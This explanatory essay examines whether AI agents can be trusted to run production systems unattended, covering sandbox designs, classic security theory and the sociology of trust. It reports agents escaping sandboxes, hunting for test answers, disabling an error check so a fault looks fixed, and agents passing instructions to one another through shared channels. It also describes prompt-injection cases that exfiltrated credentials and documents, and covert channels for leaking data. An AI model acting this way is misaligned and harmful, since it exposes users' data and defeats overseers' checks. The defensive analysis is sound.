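# Trusting AI Agents to Run Unattended: Sandboxes, Security Guarantees and Why People Trust People

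## What it means to let an AI agent run unattended

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling other services. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent acts directly, often through hundreds of small steps, each depending on the result of the last. An agent runs unattended when it works without a person approving each action or watching as it happens. The stakes are highest on a production system, the live system that users and businesses depend on, as opposed to a test copy.

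Suppose an online shop's checkout starts failing for one customer in twenty at eleven at night. The engineer on duty asks an AI agent to fix it by morning and goes to bed. The agent needs credentials, which are the passwords and keys that open the shop's logs, code and customer database. It also needs a shell, the text interface through which a person or program gives a computer commands, and network access to download software or query the payment company's service. If the fix is to reach customers before the engineer wakes up, the agent needs permission to deploy, which means replacing the code that customers are using with a new version.

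The agent could do harm with any of this access. With the database key, it could delete real orders it had mistaken for duplicates. It could leak customer records over the network. A bad deployment could turn a fault that affects one customer in twenty into one that affects everybody, with no one awake to notice. The agent could also switch off the check that raises the error. The error count would then drop to zero, and in the morning the engineer would read that the fault was gone when it was still there.

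Engineers use the term blast radius for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. An agent that can only read the shop's logs has a small blast radius. If it can also rewrite the database and deploy code, the blast radius includes most of the business. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access the task needs. This is hard to apply when the cause of a fault is still unknown, because nobody knows exactly what access the repair will need. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, write in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. They now describe that level of access as routine.

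### How far agents have come by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and put the horizon of leading models at around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

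A repair that would take an engineer a full working day is within an agent's range only in the sense that the agent should succeed about half the time, which is a poor rate for a repair service. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can safely act alone. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who hands over a fault at bedtime can't easily tell which group it belongs to.

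METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score, and live services are messier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a harsher conclusion using data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the two companies. Faisal reports that Naam estimated time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google at an 80% success rate, while extrapolations of METR's chart gave estimates 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap must come from the choice of tasks. The rate of improvement looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon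 trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The overnight repair is only partly like METR's tasks, because anyone can check whether the checkout works again, but it is much harder to establish whether the new code has damaged something else.

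### Approving each step, or limiting what the agent can reach

To limit the damage, a company can keep a person in charge of the agent's actions, usually through permission prompts, which ask the person to approve the agent's next action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, started out this way. It could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. That alone is little evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. Permission prompts don't work at all at night, when each one either wakes the engineer or stops the repair.

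Another model can approve the agent's commands. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier model sorts each proposed command as acceptable or risky. It holds up only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Anthropic therefore recommends using it inside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code inside it can reach. Unlike the prompt, it does not require anyone to judge whether an action is wise, because it is meant to make dangerous actions impossible. One part of a sandbox is egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent that limits where data may go. A sandbox escape occurs when an agent or program reaches something its sandbox was meant to block.

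Sandboxes and unattended operation go together in practice. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could act freely within the sandbox's limits. The company also supplies a ready-made container, one of the kinds of sandbox described below, so that Claude Code can run without approvals, with the container's limits replacing a person's supervision.

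### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

How much a boundary can do depends on what is on each side of it. The kernel, the core of an operating system, matters most because a program has to go through it to open a file, send data or start another program.

A process sandbox is the lightest arrangement. The agent's code runs as an ordinary program, and the kernel blocks some of its requests. The code shares the kernel, disk and hardware with everything else on the computer, and only the kernel's rules keep them apart. In Claude Code's version, the agent can write inside its working folder and has no network access by default, but it can read files elsewhere. Such a sandbox starts almost instantly, which suits a programmer working at the same machine.

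A container gives a program its own view of the computer, with separate files and a separate list of running programs. An ordinary container still shares the host's kernel with all the other containers on that machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. Some designs add a layer between the container and the kernel. Anthropic, for example, runs the code that Claude writes in its chat service inside gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests in its own substitute kernel so that fewer reach the real one. The files in these containers last for a single session. The agent cannot touch the user's own files, which tightly limits both the damage it can do and the range of useful work.

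A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel. It shares the host's physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides that hardware among virtual machines. Code that took over the virtual machine's kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor. Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because its users often cannot judge whether a command is safe. The virtual machine can access only the folders that the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside it.

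Stronger isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the part that directs the agent outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also complained that their monitoring software could not see into the virtual machine. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which it concedes is not as good as live monitoring. That is a real loss when nobody is watching the agent, because the monitoring software might have raised an alarm.

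With any of these designs, the owner still has to decide what to let through. *Sandboxing*, a short guide for software engineers, recommends that the agent work in isolation and that a person review the result before it is added to the real code. This is sound advice for most programming, but in the shop's case it would leave customers without a working checkout until morning. For the agent to finish the job at night, someone has to give it credentials that work outside the sandbox.

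### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the dangers by where they start: with the user, with the agent or with an outside attacker.

Users can do harm on purpose or through carelessness. They may ask the agent to skip a check that annoys them or run a destructive command they do not understand. The shop's engineer might tell the agent to ignore failing tests in order to get to bed sooner.

The agent can also take a harmful action that nobody requested. Weaker models tend to misread situations and make mistakes. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but they are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In both cases the model pursued a legitimate goal by a route the designers had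 failed to close, which required no hostility towards the user.

An outside attacker can plant instructions in what the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it has no sure way to tell them apart. In the shop's case, an attacker could plant instructions in a customer's order note or in the documentation of a software library. Even a tool that has been checked can fetch a document that contains such instructions. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, in about 0.1% of single attempts. When they could adapt and try a hundred times, the rate rose to between 5% and 6%. An attacker has many chances to try against an agent that reads logs, messages and web pages all night.

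Real cases do not always fit under one heading. In a February 2026 security exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request to run a task in Claude Code. One step sent the employee's login credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher, playing the attacker, had written the instructions, but Claude received them from the user, so defences designed to detect departures from what the user wants had nothing to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It did not test that, and a contractor might well have asked why the job involved sending passwords out of the company. Anthropic proposes keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the transfer with egress control, a remedy that does not depend on what a contractor would have done.

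### Trust, reliance and two separate questions

People rely on a lock or a smoke alarm when they act on the expectation that it will work, without thinking that it owes them anything. Trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to them and expecting them to do as they should. A broken lock is annoying, but it hasn't let its owner down the way a colleague who leaves the door open has.

The overnight repair raises two questions that are easy to confuse. Does a boundary around the agent remove the need to trust it? And do people give other people trust that they withhold from systems?

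Boundaries are useful because they work whatever the source of the harm. If credentials never enter the sandbox, no careless user, misbehaving model or attacker can take them from it. Boundaries protect less well against misuse of access that the agent needs. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude Cowork send a user's documents to an attacker's account. This did not require escaping the sandbox, because the documents left through Anthropic's own service, which the egress control had to allow for the product to work. Similarly, the shop can shut the agent out of every system except the checkout, but the agent must be able to change the checkout to repair it.

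The shop already lets the engineer on duty do all of this at night. That engineer holds the same credentials, can delete the same database and usually works unobserved, yet few managers would think of confining them to a virtual machine. *Sandboxing* compares an agent with full access to an intern who gets administrator rights to the production servers on the first day. The comparison is fair up to a point, but interns become engineers, and the company eventually gives them those rights. It may do so because it has seen evidence that they are reliable, or because it knows them, pays them and can hold them to account. An agent could match the engineer's record of successful repairs without the company knowing it, paying it or being able to hold it to account.

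## What a sandbox can and cannot guarantee: security theory

Computer scientists worried about running untrusted programs long before AI agents existed. In the early 1970s, many customers shared one large computer, and a customer might want to use another firm's program to calculate taxes, for example, without letting that firm see the figures. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how the customer could run the program and be sure that it passed nothing back to the program's owner. Much of the theory of sandboxes starts from this note.

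### The confinement problem

Lampson assumed that the computer could already stop a program from opening files it had no right to open. The program might still do its job badly or leak the customer's data. Bad work leaves the customer with wrong answers as evidence for demanding compensation, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad work, short of certifying the program, and concentrated on leaks. Lecture slides from UT Austin on coding agents make a similar distinction between damaged files, which recovery tools can restore, and disclosures, which nobody can undo.

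The program can leak the data in obvious ways, such as saving it in a file that its owner reads later or sending it to another of the owner's programs. Other leaks are harder to spot. The owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, so the program can encode data in the amounts it charges. The bill is a legitimate channel, which the program needs for its ordinary business. The program can also vary how hard it works the machine, while a second program measures the slowdown and reads off the message. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information.

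Narrowing a channel slows a leak but doesn't stop it. If a bill can show only 1,000 different totals, each bill carries at most about ten bits of information, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Leaking a 128-bit encryption key would then take 13 bills, which is good protection against a program that bills once a month. But an agent that sends 10,000 network requests in a night could leak the same key by hiding one bit in every 78th request.

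The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even asking the operating system for a file is a call and can leak information. His alternative was a rule he called transitivity, which requires that any program a confined program calls also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. The operating system can then hold the remaining channels to values the customer has set in advance, for example by fixing the bill or slowing the program down so that its workload reveals nothing. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

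The agent could not repair the online shop overnight if it were totally isolated, because it has to reach the payment company, the shop's code and the live checkout. The shop also faces both of Lampson's dangers. A sandbox mainly defends against leaks and trespass, rather than bad repairs.

### The parts that have to work

Lampson's trusted operating system is an early version of what engineers now call the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For an ordinary container, this includes the host machine's whole kernel. For a virtual machine, it includes the hypervisor and the physical processor. The central component is the reference monitor, which checks requests for access. It must check every request, be protected from alteration by the programs it controls, and be small enough for people to examine completely.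 The Linux kernel, on which most containers run, has tens of millions of lines of code and is clearly too large to meet the last requirement.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that engineers still use. A protection mechanism should be small and simple, because normal use won't reveal an unintended way in and people have to find it by reading the code. It should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A forgotten rule then blocks legitimate work and somebody complains, but if access were allowed by default, a forgotten rule would leave a hole that nobody reports. The mechanism should check every access, and its strength should not depend on keeping the design secret.

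Under the remaining principles, an important action should need two separate keys where possible. Each program should have least privilege, meaning only the access its task requires. Programs should share as few mechanisms as they can, since anything they share may carry information between them. Finally, the protection should be easy for people to use correctly, which permission prompts were not once approval fatigue set in.

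Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why such principles cannot guarantee security. A secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that it does would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

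The principle of open design matters to anyone choosing a sandbox today. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account of its own products for supplying that detail. Good documentation helps users judge whether a sandbox protects against the dangers they face, though it does not make the sandbox stronger. For example, a user who did not know that Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing more tightly than reading might leave passwords where the agent can read them. Anthropic has also published that sandbox's source code, so outsiders can check the description against the program.

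### Thompson's compiler

Reading a program's source code does not always reveal what the program will do. A compiler translates the source code people write into the instructions a machine runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described a doctored compiler that secretly added a password he knew when it translated the login program of the Unix operating system.

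Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the trick, so Thompson added a second one. An earlier copy of the compiler translated each new one, so he made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks into the new copy. After doing this once, he could delete every trace from the source. A reader would then find nothing wrong in the source code of the compiler or the login program, but Thompson could still log in as any user.

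Thompson's moral was that you can't trust code "that you did not totally create yourself". The compiler was only an example, and the same attack could be hidden in the hardware's built-in instructions, where he thought it would be almost impossible to detect. A line at the top of the published lecture suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Thompson ended by criticising the press for making heroes of teenage hackers. He argued that breaking into a computer should carry the same social stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house, even if the door is unlocked.

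Thompson showed that source code alone cannot establish whether a program can be trusted. He did not show that people's characters are easier to inspect than their programs, and a reputable programmer can unknowingly use a doctored compiler. His advice to trust the people who wrote the software is also harder to apply to an AI agent. Engineers write the software around the model, but the model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody has written it out line by line. Trusting the people behind an agent therefore has to mean trusting a company's training and testing.

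### What a machine-checked proof establishes

The strongest evidence available for a piece of software is a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. The best-known example for an operating system is seL4, a microkernel (a very small kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs). The version that researchers first verified had about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code.

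To verify the kernel, the team wrote a precise specification of everything it may do. They then proved that the C code does only what the specification permits. A program called a proof assistant checks each step of the proof. Unlike testing, which can find bugs only in the situations somebody tries, a proof covers every situation within its model.

In 2009 the proof connected only the C code to the specification. The team later showed that the specification implies the security properties they wanted: a program cannot alter data without permission, and it cannot learn data it has no right to. On some processors they also proved that the machine instructions match the C code. Users of seL4 on those processors don't have to trust the compiler, so Thompson's trick would not work there. His warning about hardware still applies, because the proof takes the hardware on trust. seL4's *What the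 Proofs Assume* lists what must hold for the results to apply:

- The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- The assembly code correctly manages the processor's caches and its table of memory addresses.
- The startup code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel properly and leaves it in the right initial state.
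- The kernel's own use of memory meets certain conditions. The team proved these conditions but chose the list by hand, so human error is possible.
- No device that can write directly to memory, bypassing the processor, misbehaves.
- For the secrecy result only, the model includes every channel through which information could travel. The team knows this to be false, and the proof does not cover leaks through timing.

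The proof also assumes that mathematical logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked the proof correctly. The team considers both assumptions much safer than those about hardware and startup.

A list like this is useful because engineers can examine a few specific claims instead of thousands of lines of code that might be wrong. It also shows how narrow the guarantee is. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where the work began, noted that the secrecy proof required direct memory access by devices to be off and the communication channels between separated parts of the system to stay fixed while it ran. An agent tracing an unknown fault may well need connections that nobody planned for.

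Andronick warns against treating a verified kernel as a verified system in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*. Some configurations of seL4 have no proof, and a designer can set up a verified one badly. The seL4 team adds that users may expect behaviour that no proved property covers. If the shop ran its agent on a perfectly verified kernel, the proof would assure the owner that the agent could not open the customer database without the key. The specification would not cover whether the agent should have the key or what it would do with it.

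### The confused deputy

A program can do damage without exceeding its permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder so that it could save usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that folder.

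The failure happened without a break-in because the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, and no way to specify which to use. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The last version of the rules for opening a file that Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies one thing and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would have to supply a capability for the file to receive it, and no customer would have one for the billing file.

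An AI agent is a deputy of this kind, and easier to confuse. It holds the owner's credentials and reads text from strangers. Capabilities help, because an agent with no token for the billing records cannot damage them, whatever it reads. But in Hardy's compiler, a programmer had decided in advance which token went with which task, whereas a language model chooses while it works, based on text that an attacker may have written. If it holds a valid token for the checkout, a misleading error report can still lead it to make a harmful change to the checkout.

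The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource, which a sandbox controls, and what the agent may do there, which requires a separate set of rules. In CoSAI's example, a gym agent's permissions specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to the person it is for, the thing it affects and the conditions under which it is allowed. Such rules could have protected the gym's other members. But whoever writes them has to know in advance what a legitimate request looks like, which is difficult when the agent's job is to find an unknown fault.

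### A repair has to reach what it repairs

The agent can be sure of finishing the overnight repair only if the sandbox permits every action the repair might need. The tightest sandbox that meets this condition permits only those actions, so it blocks every harmful action except the ones the repair might need. For many jobs, there are very few such exceptions. An agent that summarises documents, for example, needs to read them and write a page of text, which gives it little ability to do harm.

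On a production system, many of the permissions an agent needs for its work could also let it cause harm. To repair the checkout, the agent needs permission to deploy a new version of it. Access rules cannot prevent harmful deployments while allowing safe ones, because the harm depends on the code in the new version. Blocking the agent's access to the live system would remove the danger, but it would also prevent the repair.

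Microsoft faced this problem with Azure SRE Agent, built for engineers who keep live services running. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes the two obvious arrangements as unsatisfactory because human review makes the agent safer but limits what it can do alone, while permanent credentials let it work alone at greater risk. Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the software that runs it, which is a better place for the rules because an attacker can't talk ordinary software out of enforcing them. Someone still has to decide which changes to a live service the rules should allow.

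### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it makes this trade in three of its products. It chose a different boundary for each, based on what the agent needs and how well the user can supervise it.

| Product and design | Boundary | Cost | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai: throwaway container | gVisor, plus the isolation of Anthropic's own servers | Starting a container; no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files | The temporary container |
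| Claude Code: local sandbox | Operating-system rules that restrict writing and block the network by default | Little delay, but the user must be able to understand commands | The working folder on the user's computer |
| Claude Cowork: virtual machine | A hypervisor and a separate kernel | Starting a whole virtual machine; security software cannot see inside | The folders the user selects, plus any services the user connects |

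These blast radii hold only if nobody makes an exception. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits on each command, so a tired user or a persuasive planted instruction can cause a command to run without them. The first version of Cowork had no component that could grant an exception. Anthropic has since moved the part that directs the agent out of the virtual machine, and says this made little difference to security because the code the agent runs is still inside.

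Cowork also lets the user limit what the agent can do within a folder. The user can let it read only, read and write, or read and write but not delete. The last setting is a small step from controlling which files the agent can reach towards controlling what it does with them. It would stop the agent from deleting a spreadsheet, but presumably not from filling it with wrong figures.

None of the three blast radii in the table includes a production system. In the throwaway container, the shop's agent could write a possible fix but not install it. In Claude Code's sandbox, it could edit a copy of the checkout in the working folder, but someone would have to open the network before it could deploy. In Cowork, the shop would first have to connect the live service. Once the agent can deploy, the blast radius grows to include the checkout and everyone who uses it, though the container, the sandbox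 and the virtual machine still protect everything else.

Anthropic reports that the standard parts of its sandboxes held and that the parts it built itself failed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code with the same cause. The program acted on a project folder's contents before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so an attacker who prepared the folder could run code on the user's computer. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the check existed but did not cover every access. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer.

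The standard parts had survived years of attack by skilled people, which is evidence that they are secure, though weaker than a proof. That evidence also predates the most capable hacking models. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded from its own trials with a specialised OpenAI model that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent skilled in cyberattacks. Anthropic's experience shows which parts failed first, but not how long the others would hold against an agent trying to get out.

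### Two failures with the walls intact

Two of the incidents Anthropic says it learned most from involved no sandbox escape. In one, a user's documents leaked from Cowork through Anthropic's own service. Like the bill in Lampson's example, that service was a channel the program needed for its ordinary work.

Cowork's egress control checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it. When Anthropic approved its own service as a destination so that Claude could run, it also allowed file uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic now treats approving a destination as permitting everything that anyone can do there. It fixed the flaw by adding a filter inside Cowork's virtual machine that passes a request only if it carries the credential issued to that machine. The filter had to be there because, at the server, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

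In the other incident, an exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into having Claude send out login credentials. Here Hardy's problem arose one step earlier, with the employee, who was also a deputy.

Anthropic points out that when a planted instruction makes an agent send data out through a permitted service, the log records a successful, authorised request that looks normal. A shop that planned to review the night's work in the morning might never find the leak, though it would easily find a broken checkout.

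After the exercise, staff shared the harmful prompt on Slack, the company's chat service, to discuss it. Then someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so several more agents could now see an instruction that had already tricked one. The staff added a distinctive piece of text so that they would notice if any of these agents picked it up.

### When isolated agents share a channel

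Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, built a general argument on this kind of exposure after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) weighs two positions. Many security specialists blame the AI companies for building poor sandboxes. Many alignment researchers, who work on giving models the right goals, reply that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent that also needs outside information. Green agrees with the security specialists that the companies have done containment badly, so badly that nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure were at fault.

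Green doubts that a stronger sandbox would be enough, because a useful agent needs a constant flow of information. He compares its sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. The walls are still useful because they force all the traffic through the gate, where someone can inspect it. But agents produce far too much traffic for people to read, so another model has to inspect it, and anyone who doesn't trust models to behave still has to rely on one.

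Green worries more about obedient agents. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes found they could leave instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the agents that read the instructions changed what they did. A malicious instruction could spread like a computer worm through email, chat or shared documents, with each agent passing it to the next, even if every sandbox worked perfectly. Green expects this to happen eventually, even to Muse, Meta's personal agent, whose security design he admires. OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, but Green knows of no such attack outside a laboratory.

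Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a program that receives calls from a confined program must itself be trusted or confined, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted programs to share as little as possible for the same reason. Agents that act on each other's messages should therefore count as one agent whose blast radius is everything that any of them can reach. People already build systems like this. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) gives instructions for running three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, each with its own set of abilities, and connecting them through a shared chat server. The sandboxes keep one agent from taking over another's tools, but they cannot stop it from asking the other agent to use them.

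Suppose the shop has a support agent that reads customers' messages but cannot deploy code, and a repair agent that can deploy code but never reads customers' messages. Each looks safe enough on its own, but the support agent writes a list of reported faults that the repair agent reads, so a customer's message can influence the code of the live checkout even though neither agent has exceeded its permissions.

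The best reply to Green is that a company can restrict both the channel and the credentials. CoSAI recommends reducing authority each time one agent hands a task to another. In November 2026 Willison released sandboxes that have a list of permitted destinations and let the agent make authorised requests without being given the password. He describes a similar earlier product in which the agent holds a meaningless placeholder, and a filter outside the sandbox substitutes the real password as a request leaves for an approved service.

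In the shop, the support agent could report each fault as an order number and one of 64 error codes. Choosing from 64 codes conveys six bits, which is too little to talk an honest repair agent into anything or to carry a worm of the kind Green describes. The protection is weaker if both agents are trying to communicate, since they could spell out a message over many reports. That was Lampson's original problem, in which the program's owner was always waiting to receive the data. The narrower channel would also prevent the support agent from explaining that payments fail only when a customer goes back to change the address, which the repair agent may need to know.

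Narrower credentials help whether or not the agents are honest. The repair agent can work with a token that covers only the checkout and expires in the morning, and it may not need the customer database at all. Placeholders stop the agent from giving the password away, but while the job lasts, every request it sends to the approved service still goes out with the real password attached.

Green's point about wardens also doesn't hold for some of these controls. Anthropic's new filter compares a credential with the expected one, which takes no intelligence. Nor does enforcing a fixed limit on refunds. A check needs judgement when it concerns meaning, such as whether a new version of the checkout repairs the fault or makes it worse. Automatic tests catch some bad versions. To catch the rest, the shop has to rely on either a person, who is asleep, or a model.

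Even with all these restrictions, a false fault report could lead the repair agent to install a checkout that charges customers twice. The owner would find out by morning, restore the old version and refund the money. Without the restrictions, the same report might have led the agent to send the customer database to a stranger, and no one could have undone that.

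## Why trust is given to people: sociology and philosophy

The owner of the online shop lets the engineer on duty work alone at night but wants a sandbox around the agent. People often defend this difference by saying that we trust people, not systems.

An owner may trust an engineer more than an AI agent for different reasons, and what the owner should do next depends on which is right. The reason may be that people feel warmer towards other people than towards machines, in which case a friendlier agent would help. It may be accountability, because an employer can sack or sue an engineer but not a program. Somebody would then have to bear the cost when the agent fails. Or trust in a system may really be trust in the people who build it, run it and vouch for it, in which case the owner should examine the company that sells the agent.

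### Trust as a way of living with uncertainty

In *Trust and Power*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1979) treated trust as a way of reducing complexity. An owner going to bed can't consider everything the engineer might do before morning, so trusting the engineer means setting most of those possibilities aside. Luhmann distinguished personal trust, which comes from familiarity and past dealings, from system trust, which is confidence in an institution or an abstract system.

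Luhmann's later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000) distinguishes trust from familiarity and confidence. Familiarity is the background of known things against which people form expectations. People have confidence when they expect something without considering an alternative, as when they leave home in the morning without a weapon. Trust involves a choice, as when parents leave a babysitter unsupervised. They could have stayed at home, and they might lose far more than the evening out is worth. People blame something outside themselves when confidence fails, but when trust fails they also regret their own decision.

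By this test, handing the repair to an agent is an act of trust, because the owner could leave the checkout until morning, and a leaked customer database would cost far more than a night of failed payments. If every shop used agents and none kept an engineer on call, owners might stop seeing an alternative, and their trust would turn into confidence even if the technology stayed the same. Luhmann gave elections as an example of the reverse, since they can turn confidence in politicians into trust by giving voters a choice.

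The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), thought that Luhmann had treated trust too much as a deliberate choice. Giddens saw trust as usually a continuous state, and few people weigh the alternatives each time they climb the stairs at home. He also rejected Luhmann's claim that people who do nothing run no risk. The shop example supports him, since an owner who lets nobody touch the checkout overnight keeps losing one customer in twenty.

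Giddens traced the need for trust to missing information. Nobody would need to trust a person whose actions and thoughts they could always see, or a system they fully understood. An agent's actions are easier to make visible than an engineer's, because software can record every command the agent runs, but the record helps only if somebody reads it in time to act on it.

### Betrayal and disappointment

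The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from reliance by how each can fail, and argued that trust also depends on the other person's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them, because they were relying on his habits, not his goodwill. Similarly, shoppers who no longer trust the people around them after somebody has poisoned food on the shelves can still rely on security guards to deter poisoners.

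Goodwill in this sense need not be warm. Baier's examples include strangers in isolated library aisles and enemies who hold their fire when they see a white flag. Unlike a clock, these people can wrong somebody and deserve blame for it. Her account therefore supports the point about accountability more than the one about warmth.

Baier analysed trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something the first person cares about. The trusted person has to judge how to look after that thing and where the job ends. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. But a stranger who pushes someone out of the path of falling masonry deserves thanks, even though nobody gave permission.

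Access rules written in advance would handle both cases badly, but people usually learn the limits of a job without being given a list of rules. An agent that could do the same would need fewer rules, but its owner would then depend on its judgement instead of the sandbox.

### Warmth towards people

Giddens offers the best theoretical support for the importance of warmth. Drawing on the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, he argued that children learn to count on particular people before they gain a wider sense that the world is stable, and that throughout life people need others they can trust. Trust between people is rewarding because each responds to the other, while an abstract system offers reliability without that response. For example, patients whose routine operation goes wrong get little comfort from learning how rarely that happens.

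Giddens was writing about things like aircraft, banks and tap water, but a conversational agent responds to users, often sympathetically, and can remember what they told it. If people mainly want warmth, a polite agent may give them something close enough, whether or not it feels anything.

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control it. They expected trust to matter more as companies moved to self-directed teams, whose work managers could not watch directly. The owner of an unattended agent is in much the same position as those managers.

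Mayer and colleagues identify three things that make a party trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular field. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person trusting them. Integrity is keeping to principles that person accepts. Warmth is mostly evidence of benevolence and is only weak evidence of ability or integrity.

A shop owner might trust an engineer who has repaired the checkout before (ability), cares whether the shop survives (benevolence) and refuses to look up a neighbour's orders (integrity). The owner can judge an AI agent's ability from its record on similar repairs, and its integrity from conduct such as whether it fixes a fault or switches off the check that reports it. Benevolence is harder to establish, because friendly words take an agent no effort and its developer can train it to produce them. Charming fraudsters present the same difficulty, and Baier remarked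 that criminals, rather than moral philosophers, have been the experts on the different forms of trust.

### What holding someone to account requires

The political scientist Russell Hardin argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that people trust those who have their own reasons to take the truster's interests seriously, usually because the trusted person wants the relationship to continue. He calls this "encapsulated interest". For example, a mechanic who hopes a customer will come back has a reason to mend the car properly. The truster also has to know about those reasons. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin treats a long relationship as only one source of such knowledge, so a person could also trust a stranger whose situation they understand well.

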